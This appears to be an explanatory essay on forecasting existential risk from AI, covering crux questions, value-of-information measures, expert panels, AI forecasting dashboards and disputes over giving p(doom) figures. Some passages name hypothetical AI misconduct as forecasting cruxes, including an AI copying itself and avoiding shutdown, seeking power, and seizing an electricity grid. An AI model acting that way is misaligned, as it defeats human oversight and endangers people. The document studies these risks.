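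Making a question precise enough to score can also change its meaning. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040. The question defined this by performance on graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, because forecasters needed something they could check. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% estimate but thought it meant very little, since passing exams doesn't even show that an AI could do somebody's job.

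The objections that there is no reference class and no tested theory apply to every estimate of existential catastrophe from AI, however it is worded. They apply to Christiano's and Carlsmith's careful breakdowns, and to 0.1% as much as to 50%. But a breakdown gives readers reasons they can examine, and some of those reasons concern events in the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people in two opposing groups, and asked them which questions resolving by 2030 would most change their minds. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%.

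## Conditional questions that can be answered within a few years

These two groups were looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would noticeably change someone's estimate of a larger risk. If a crux resolves by 2030, people can score forecasts of it without waiting for the end of the century.

### From a worry to a forecasting question

To turn "AI will make cybercrime much worse" into a question that can resolve, a writer has to choose an event, a threshold, a date and a source to settle the answer. "Will victims report to the FBI more than $50 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2028?" has all four. Reported losses for 2025 were nearly $21 billion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected $35 billion for 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid.

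A precise wording can exclude events that people had in mind. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

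A precise question can also have an answer that isn't useful. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. They gave little thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes or laptops, so even a perfect forecast would have helped them little. Forecasters therefore need some way to tell which questions are worth asking.

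### How much an answer is worth

Suppose Rosa puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a certain crux is 20% likely to happen, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 30%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen follows from these numbers, because the two possibilities have to average out at 10%:

P(catastrophe | no crux) = (10% − 20% × 30%) / 80% = 5%

If Rosa wouldn't be willing to come down to 5%, at least one of her other numbers is wrong.

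Someone who reports a probability p and believes it has an expected Brier score of p × (1 − p). Rosa's is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Once she knows the answer to the crux, she expects it to be

20% × (0.3 × 0.7) + 80% × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.08

The crux is worth 0.01 to her. Since a perfect score is 0, it takes her about 11% of the way there.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use a measure based on logarithms instead of squares, which they call the value of information. A person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, measured in bits, is

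H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty, measured in bits, is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 for someone who is certain. Rosa's is 0.469 bits now, and she expects it to be 20% × 0.881 + 80% × 0.286, or about 0.405, once the crux resolves. She therefore expects resolving the crux to remove about 14% of her uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by this percentage. A question that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would score 100%.

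The two measures roughly agree for Rosa, but they can differ a lot when the probabilities are tiny. One superforecaster in the study put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and said it would rise to 10% after an event they considered 0.5% likely. That event is worth 5% of the maximum by the squared measure and 25% by the logarithmic one.

### Questions drawn from interviews

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named reasonably likely events that would change this estimate, usually one for each of three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and said how much each would change it. These linked questions form a conditional tree, a diagram with the final probability at the end of each branch.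 Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions. They adjusted the thresholds so that neither answer was too close to certain, because people learn nothing new from a question they can already answer.

Eight superforecasters, who all put the risk of extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each question. The researchers also asked colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well to predict which questions those experts would value, but the predictions were poor. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 experts answered a few each. On average, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%. The table shows the average share of each group's uncertainty that some of the questions would remove.

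| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk of a repeat (by 2050) | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling, using their money or going online (by 2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power (by 2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
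| Experts conclude that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap (by 2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention to safety (by 2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned (by 2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters tended to value questions about visible harm, while the experts learned most from questions about alignment. The samples are too small to support much more than that, since only four to six experts answered each question and a single person could decide the ranking. The superforecaster whose estimate would jump from 0.1% to 10% gave that answer about the second event in the table. Without it, the question's score among superforecasters would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers in the average because an unusual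 opinion among eight people might represent a real faction in a larger group.

They also compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. Nine of the 13 gave the superforecasters more information than any of the ten popular questions did. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A popular question about whether an AI would pass a version of the Turing test, in which a machine imitates a human in conversation, scored only 0.27%.

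The comparison was somewhat unfair to the platforms. The researchers chose most of their 13 questions because they had done well in the first round, partly with the same eight superforecasters, but chose the platforms' questions by how many people had answered them. People often answer questions that interest them, regardless of what those questions imply about extinction. Leaving out the one unusual answer would reduce the ratio from nine to about six. The experts, whom the comparison left out, rated one popular question, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, above all but two of the new questions they saw.

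Seven of the superforecasters later considered every combination of answers to four of the best questions. On average, they would multiply their estimate by 10.7 if all four bad events happened and by about 0.3 if none did. Their average estimate had risen to 0.94% by then, so the worst case would take it to about 10%, still below the experts' starting estimate of 17%.

### Two groups that hardly moved

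The 20% and 0.12% come from an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

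During the project, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the project's arguments.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their minds. The worried group would become somewhat less concerned if years of progress passed without one. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated, weren't a strong crux for either side.

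Even so, the researchers expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. This is partly arithmetic. Suppose both sides think a crux is 50% likely, and a worried person would move from 20% to 30% if it happens and to 10% if it doesn't, while a sceptic would move from 1% to 1.5% or 0.5%. The gap is 19 points now and would become either 28.5 or 9.5, which average 19. Unless their estimates would cross, a crux brings two people closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is. As the institute pointed out, people who knew of a question likely to settle their dispute would already disagree less.

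The two groups' views about the distant future explain more of the gap. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They put the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being, at 40% and 30% respectively.

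One of the sceptics, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, said the group broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1% to 1% was frighteningly high, so their 0.12% estimate didn't mean they thought AI was safe.

The researchers also thought that each side understood the other's arguments well, but one reader of the summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried group's position left out that group's own first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Soares made the same point in his objection to Carlsmith.

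### Waiting for the answers

Most of the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030, and many of those from the interviews resolve later. McCaslin and colleagues proposed following up from 2030 to see whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. There appears to be no published result yet, even for questions that events might have settled early.

Two of the seven superforecasters in the later survey had roughly quadrupled their estimates in less than a year, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The remaining five hadn't changed theirs. This is the nearest thing to a result, but it came years before any of the shortlisted questions was due. McCaslin and colleagues suggested that events in the meantime, or the exercise of thinking through the sixteen combinations, might have caused the increases.

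Events can also resemble a crux without resolving it. The answer to the power-seeking question in the table is yes only if developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI because of power-seeking behaviour, at a cost of more than $5 million. Hacking is on the question's list of such behaviours, but the AI-powered hack of the software company Hugging Face, which Harford mentioned in September 2026, is not enough by itself for a yes. A superforecaster could therefore find the hack alarming without having stated how it would change their forecast.

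When a crux resolves, it tests only part of what a person said. If Rosa's event happens, her 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, but nobody can score the 30% to which she then raises her estimate of AI doom. Others can usefully check whether she made the update she promised, but not whether 30% was right.

Conditional questions work better when the final outcome will also be known soon. On Metaculus they come in pairs, with users forecasting the same outcome both if some event happens and if it doesn't. Once people know whether the event happened, the site cancels the half that no longer applies. Prediction markets have to refund bets on the cancelled half, which is one reason they have been slow to try conditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Metaculus' *AI Safety* collects questions on near-term risks and on progress in reducing them, which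 could serve as either half of such a pair. If the outcome is extinction by 2100, though, the remaining half has the same scoring problem as p(doom).

### The expert panel's forecasts of major risks

Researchers can survey the same people repeatedly to see whether their views change, instead of asking them what would change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Most of the forecasts are about ordinary, measurable effects. For example, the median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity and assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030.

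Narayanan advises the panel despite his objections to estimates of existential risk. He considers the panel extremely valuable, according to the 2026 introduction to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

The panel forecast major risks in its ninth round, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. It also asked for estimates under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is at most a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The middle row below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

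| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates have an advantage over most conditional ones because it should be fairly clear by 2030 which scenario came closer. If progress has been rapid and the same experts still give 5% for 2100, they will have to explain what else changed.

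The panel, superforecasters and members of the public also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given much lower estimates of extinction than experts. Their estimate was higher than the experts' on this question, so their low estimates of extinction don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

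*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, compares questions from forecasting sites. One is about a disaster that kills a million people or does $100 billion of damage, and another is about a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Forecasters thought the first was more likely, even though its death threshold was ten times as high, probably because economic damage alone was enough and the disaster could come from people misusing AI.

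Definitions of "catastrophic" can differ even more. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks an average chance of more than 10% of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The panel's estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.3%. But the MIT survey counted a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, while the panel's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, so the two results don't show that the experts disagree.

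### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is the project involving Tetlock that Harford described. Every week, several leading AI models search the web and submit probabilities with short explanations. At its launch on 11 September 2026, the project used four models (GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro) and published the median of their answers.

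One loss level they forecast is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore reach the same level as a deadly epidemic. This lets the institute put different kinds of harm on one scale, but "100,000 deaths" on the dashboard doesn't necessarily mean that the models are predicting deaths.

The models' estimates for the largest disaster, the death of at least a tenth of humanity with AI as the immediate cause, were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two are more than twice the panel's estimates. (Harford's "less than 5 per cent" for 2050 came later that month, perhaps after an update.) The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Even similar estimates would have been weak evidence, since the models can access the same web pages, including the panel's published forecasts.

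The case for taking AI forecasts seriously is that one AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on the institute's test of forecasting skill, though that test doesn't cover catastrophes decades away. Astral Codex Ten also reports that when the institute tried AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. When asked to pretend they expected very fast AI progress, the systems raised all their AI estimates without working out what fast progress would imply.

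The project includes one conditional forecast that people can check soon. The models predicted the highest score any AI would have on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, on 10 March 2027. Their median prediction was 176. The project also asked each model to assume a score that the model gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded. On that assumption, their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. If the real score is about that high, anyone can check whether the dashboard's estimate has risen by a similar amount. The check will be imperfect because other news will also have moved the estimate, and newer models may have replaced the original four.

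### What a crux can't tell a government

The panel's table gives a risk by 2100 of 2% in the scenario where AI progress is slow and 10% in the other, but the experts didn't say that slowing AI down would reduce the risk by that much. As with estimates for different policies, the two scenarios may differ in other ways. For instance, progress might be slow because the technology turned out to be difficult, rather than because a government slowed it down.

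McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, which matters for interpreting one of their results. The superforecasters said that if no capable and aligned AI existed by 2070, they would on average lower their estimate of extinction to about 0.8 times its previous value. They probably took the lack of an aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built an AGI at all, so the result does not show that alignment research is dangerous.

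According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters can get closer to a causal answer by adding other relevant facts to the condition. For AI, one such fact might be how difficult the technology has turned out to be. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to work through but not for an AI. To test whether the results can be trusted, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do in the real world. Success in Freeciv would be encouraging, although the future of AI doesn't follow fixed rules as a game does.

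Near-term questions also leave most of the long-term uncertainty unresolved. Among the experts in the interview study, the best question for 2030 removed 1.3% of it, and the best for 2070 removed 14.7%. A government can't wait until 2070 to decide. By 2030 it will know which side made better short-term forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should count in favour of that side's estimate for 2100. The first results from the 2022 tournament showed no link between short-term accuracy and long-term estimates. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds, so some of the changes in their estimates in 2030 may come from people following one another.

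Smaller disasters are an even less reliable guide to larger ones. Someone who accepts both of the panel's medians for 2050 would see a 62% chance of a disaster that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 2% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity. The larger disaster would also count as the smaller one, so if this person learns only that the smaller one has happened, their estimate for the larger one rises from 2% to about 3% (2% / 62%). The change is small because the smaller disaster was already likely.

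Some of the panel's forecasters expected early disasters to push governments into protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, so a smaller disaster might make a larger one less likely. The most informative question for the superforecasters combined a million deaths with an ineffective response, presumably because deaths alone could have either raised or lowered their estimates of the larger risk.

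The disaster that matters may also be one that nobody has listed. Samotsvety (2024), a team of forecasters, estimated the chances of various calamities that might precede an existential catastrophe. Although they had tried hard to list everything, they rated something they hadn't thought of as one of the most likely sources of catastrophe. One member of the team found this worrying, because the usual rules for updating a probability fail when the right possibility is missing from the list.

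Using cruxes still requires a single-number estimate. Rosa couldn't calculate the value of her crux without first giving an estimate of 10%, and McCaslin and colleagues began every interview by asking for the chance of extinction. Many interviewees hesitated, and one would say only that it was between 0.1% and 50%.

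## Refusals to give a number, and the case for answering

The interviewee who would say only "between 0.1% and 50%" still ruled out a risk of 80%. Other people give no figure because they doubt their own estimate, object to the question, or think nobody could know the answer.

### Doubts about one's own number

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give his p(doom) when an interviewer asked for it. He said he was "not particularly confident" in his answer, and that the habit of demanding quick estimates "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reply.

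Low confidence is a better reason for giving a wide range than for giving nothing. Someone who says "I don't know, maybe 2% to 40%" gives both an estimate and their uncertainty about it. The contributor who posted Nanda's reply recommended that most people give ranges, and preferred them to words like "probably". Nanda's point about the custom is harder to answer, because a speaker can't control what listeners do with a range. Journalists kept quoting Christiano's 50% even after he warned how rough his figures were.

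Yudkowsky goes further and avoids turning his intuitions into percentages even in private. He thinks forcing them into numbers may do "violence to your own mind". He also objects that most people can't give such a number meaningfully because they have no training in calibration, the skill of giving probabilities that match how often things happen. As early as 2008, he advised against making up probabilities without a numerical method.

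One reader had never seen him defend this at length and thought the benefits of numbers were larger, partly because people can check them against one another. The reader who divided Buterin's 9% by his 12% could only do that because Buterin had given both. The objection about calibration is sound, but training wouldn't remove it, because even superforecasters have proved their calibration only on questions that resolve within a few years.

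Yudkowsky refuses to give a number, but the lists still put him at 95–100%. One user blamed him for the fashion for giving numbers, because his essay *Death with Dignity* had described humanity's chance of success in terms of remote log-odds. On a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about fighting for changes in the log-odds and never gave an absolute number.

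### What equal numbers hide

Yudkowsky also objects to people exchanging these figures, because two people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of how AI will develop. He compares p(doom) to an astrological sign, something people use to tell others who they are. He complained that he had spent two decades asking people to stop trading guesses about when AGI would arrive, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they invented p(doom).

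Another LessWrong user explained the first problem with averages. Two people meet at a party, each with a list of numbers, and each reports an average of seven. One list might be 6 and 8, and the other 1 and 13. They now wrongly think they agree, whereas before they spoke, they at least knew that they knew nothing about each other's list. The same user leaves numbers out of LessWrong posts because about half the comments would otherwise be about the number. This does readers no harm, since they get the argument instead.

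Some anecdotal evidence supports the astrological comparison. One user complained that people with a high p(doom) often recommend ignoring anyone with a low one, and vice versa. In a September 2026 post at Talking Points Memo, an American politics site, a writer mocked AI company employees for sorting themselves into "under 10%" guys, "over 10%" guys and "50+" guys.

### Defining the question first

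The LessWrong critic who worried about fatalism would refuse to give a number until both people in the conversation know what it measures. The critic had met people who expect terrible harm from AI but put their p(doom) at roughly 0%, because they think AI would keep a few thousand humans alive, perhaps to study them or to trade with aliens. A listener who heard only that percentage would be reassured, even though the speaker thinks AI might kill 99.999% of humanity.

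The critic doesn't mind vagueness as long as people notice it. A listener can tell that "I'm worried about AI" is vague and will ask what the speaker means, but "40%" sounds like a complete answer. A reader replied that speakers can define their terms as they answer, for instance by giving the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence. This seems right and is compatible with the critic's advice. If the speaker withholds a number only until the two people have agreed on a question, the listener loses nothing.

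The critic also warned against counting the same opinion twice. When many people separately guess the number of beans in a jar, some guess too high and others too low, so the average is often close. But suppose one person writes down 1,000, and a famous bean-counter who was about to write 5,000 sees that guess and writes 3,000 instead.

The bean-counter is sensible to do this, because another person's guess is evidence. But the average of the two written guesses is 2,000, while the average of what the two people thought on their own is 3,000. The first guess counts for three-quarters of the written average instead of half.

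Hinton's two figures raise the same problem. Someone averaging expert opinion should use his independent estimate of above 50%, but published lists, such as the one in *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026), tend to show his adjusted 10–20%. The critic's own figures are even further apart. The critic's attempts to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well always fail, which suggests a 100% chance of doom, but the number falls a lot once the critic allows for personal ignorance.

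A participant in the 2022 tournament objected that people can be humble about their own story without copying others' opinions. This participant also considers past cases, such as what happened when humans met Neanderthals and whether the first governments to train standing armies could prevent coups. People may still struggle to say how much of their final number is borrowed from others.

The critic would rather ask people what has changed their minds. A man who is gloomy by temperament might start with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, then lower them to 9 to 1 after learning of a promising alignment technique. His p(doom) of 90% would still sound hopeless, but he has divided his odds by 11, so he thinks the technique is very good news. A person who started at 50% and found the evidence equally strong would now be at about 8%.

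The example is a good argument for asking about evidence, but it doesn't remove the need for totals. Few people know directly that a piece of news was worth a factor of 11. Someone listening to the gloomy man can work out that factor only from the man's p(doom) before and after the news.

### What company leaders say instead

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks nobody is in a position to put a number on AI doom. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in early 2024, he noted that Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, disagree about the danger. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he said it was "nonsense to put a probability on it", but was sure the risk was "non-zero" and worth careful research. He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

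Disagreement between experts is a reason to distrust a probability, but it doesn't prevent anyone from giving one. If one expert says 20% and another says 0.01%, someone who thinks they are equally likely to be right should say about 10%. That figure would be fragile, but Hassabis could have given one like it and said so.

His colleague Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, gave Fortune a similar answer in August 2026. Basir reports that she dismissed estimates as "just guessing" but said the risk was "not zero". That rules out almost nothing, since it covers everything from a one-in-a-billion chance to 99%. Ibrahim had been more informative in 2023, when she signed a Center for AI Safety statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Readers could at least tell from it how much attention she thought the risk deserved.

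On 30 July 2026, a TMZ reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. In TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), Altman calls the odds "very low" but won't give a number or a range. He says anyone who would must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is the difference between eight million expected deaths and 8,000.

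In September the question became harder to avoid. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. Three days later, Fortune's editor interviewed Altman for *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026).

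Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that Altman didn't know how anyone could arrive at 10%, but thought the duty to act was the same "whether it's 10 or eight or six". He also said that nobody should be taking a risk "anywhere close to" a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. This sounds much more worried than "very low", but he was saying how much risk is acceptable, not how much he thinks there is. A listener couldn't tell whether he had become more worried since July or still thought the odds very low.

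Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to give a number, and Shontell reports his p(doom) as 10–25%. But when CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him for a percentage that same weekend, Amodei said he "used to talk in that way" and now found it more illuminating to ask which paths lead to good and bad outcomes. He thinks "a 10% chance" makes the future sound like "a roll of the dice". According to the Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he believes the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right paths and could be higher than 10% on the wrong ones. He also believes that if his side goes too slowly, the wrong people will control the technology, which would also make the chance very high.

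Of these answers, Amodei's comes closest to what Yudkowsky wanted, a separate risk for each course of action, but it leaves out how likely Amodei thinks each path is. Suppose, for illustration, that the right path carries a 2% risk and the wrong one 50%. His old range of 10–25% would then mean that he gave the world between an 83% and a 52% chance of taking the right path. Voters and legislators would presumably like to know how likely he thinks that is.

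Altman and Amodei also had commercial reasons to be careful. Business Standard's *No IPO in 2026, firm to prioritise safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June, and Prothom Alo reports that Anthropic expected to begin marketing its own listing in mid-October at the earliest. Outsiders can't tell whether a refusal to give a number was made on principle or for the sake of investors.

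Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was willing to give a number. Asked about predictions of catastrophe by 2030, he told CBS News there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending then, as Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* reports. His answer is clear, but it covers only about four years. Taken literally, it also means that no evidence could change his mind, because updating on evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

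These replies leave a listener with very different amounts of information.

| Reply | Example | Overall risks it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | Huang, 0% by 2030 | 0% |
| A range | Elon Musk, 10–20% | 10–20% |
| A lower limit | Hubinger, over 10% within a decade | 10–100% |
| A vague phrase | Altman, "very low" | Perhaps anything up to a few per cent |
| A phrase for each path | Amodei | Almost anything, without the chance of each path |
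| "Not zero" | Hassabis, Ibrahim | Anything above 0% |
| No estimate | Nanda | Anything |

A narrower answer isn't always more useful. Nanda said honestly what he didn't know, and Amodei gave listeners something to argue for. "Not zero" is the least useful answer because it sounds like an estimate but neither explains what the speaker doesn't know nor gives listeners something to argue for.

### The calls to stop in September 2026

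Hubinger's post also annoyed people who thought he should have kept the number to himself. The engineer Jake Gold argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate. He pointed out that epidemiologists in the COVID-19 pandemic had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from, while nobody has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. He also praised a response by another engineer, Bryan Cantrill, about how irresponsible it is for technologists to spread this kind of fear.

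Shendruk (2026) similarly argued in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that Hubinger's figure "sounds scientific", as though he knew something his readers didn't, and that it lends authority to what she considered a wild claim. Reporters had begun adding the same warning to their stories. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a "reality check" that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

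Gold also argued that Hubinger, who left college in 2019, and Coxon have too little experience to count as experts. This is his weakest point, because Hinton has spent a career in the field and gives a figure at least as high. Gold's argument about evidence is stronger and applies to Hinton too. It resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's, but they wanted governments to ignore such estimates, while Gold wants employees of AI companies to stop publishing them.

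He wants them to explain how things could go wrong without giving a percentage. Hubinger's post would then have said only that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Readers would still have been alarmed, but "could" fits a chance of one in a million as well as one in two. They would not have learned the most surprising thing in the post, that someone in his job thinks the chance is above one in ten. His belief is worth knowing about even if the estimate is badly wrong.

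He had also labelled it as his own opinion, writing "I personally think". Gold would probably reply that the public doesn't notice such labels, and the way the deadline changed as others discussed the estimate suggests that Gold has a point. Hubinger said "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Within about a week, Shendruk had restated this as "by 2030", and Altman was discussing a 10% chance "by the end of the decade", a date from Coxon's warning.

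A Talking Points Memo post raises a different concern, that talk of extinction makes every smaller danger look trivial. It allows that extinction may be a real risk, but says people have "no ability or framework" for assigning it a probability. It suggests thinking about cases people can picture, such as a rogue AI that seizes the Pacific Northwest's electricity grid and locks everyone else out. Engineers can study how that might happen, and forecasters could score predictions about it. But a government that prepared only for blackouts would still be acting on an unstated estimate of the risk of extinction.

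One LessWrong reader thought that unexplained figures are an appeal to authority but drew a more worrying conclusion than Gold. If experts have failed to predict when and how AI would advance, they probably can't predict its effects either, so nobody can claim to know that it will be safe. Arguing from that ignorance is probably the best way for campaigners to warn people without a number, since it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. It won't persuade anyone who thinks the risk is negligible, though, because people build most new inventions without knowing what the effects will be.

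### The case for answering

A verbal answer can hide how pessimistic a researcher is. One LessWrong user described AI safety researchers who are so cheerful at work that a visitor would take them for optimists, although some think humanity is probably doomed. When asked how high the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. Asking for their p(doom) usually reveals what they actually think, even if they first complain about the question.

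Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, has made "What's Your P(Doom)?" a regular segment. He agrees that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if everyone's estimate were between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests reject that range, either by disputing the idea of such probabilities or by giving a figure like 0.1%. He thinks the answer gives him only about one bit of information, but a very important one. His estimate is about right, because by the entropy formula, learning whether a guest belongs to a group that makes up a third of the total gives 0.92 bits.

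Shapira also finds that views on policy often follow from the number. His best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, which he thought became much clearer once Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. A gap that large probably explains much of their disagreement. But some people may dislike regulation first and settle on a low number afterwards. The rule also fails for people who give a low number because they expect humanity to slow down, since they want the same policy as many people who give a high one.

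Asking for a number works best when the host uses the question to open a longer discussion. In Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, the researcher Alex Turner answers 25%, which puts him in the same broad range as many people who are much gloomier about alignment. That segment takes three and a half minutes of an episode that lasts over an hour. Turner and the host spend much of the rest on where they disagree, including whether misuse or misalignment is the likelier route to disaster and whether today's alignment methods will hold up. Yudkowsky's complaint that equal numbers hide different models applies to the segment about the number but not to the longer discussion.

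Some defenders of asking for a number read too much into the answer. *In partial defence of p(doom)* assumes that an employee of a leading AI company who says less than 1% is probably unfamiliar with the arguments, or "maybe dumb in some ways". That may be true of some employees, but it is a poor rule for people in general. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the subject, and the sceptics as a group still ended at 0.12%. Listeners have to ask how someone reached a low number, because the number alone doesn't show their reasoning.

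The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the term p(doom) to the LessWrong critic, saying it is catchy enough to make people think about existential risk when they would otherwise ignore it. He asked whether the critic objected to election prediction markets, which also produce single probabilities. The critic replied that an election market has a definite question, and that p(doom) isn't the only way to get attention. The scenario *AI 2027* and METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete have both drawn attention.

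Both sides could cite events in September. Axios judged that Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it, but Hubinger's post contained both a senior colleague's support and a percentage, so nobody can tell which of the two had that effect. Many people then dismissed the post as a blunder or as marketing, as King had predicted they would with odd claims that had percentages attached.

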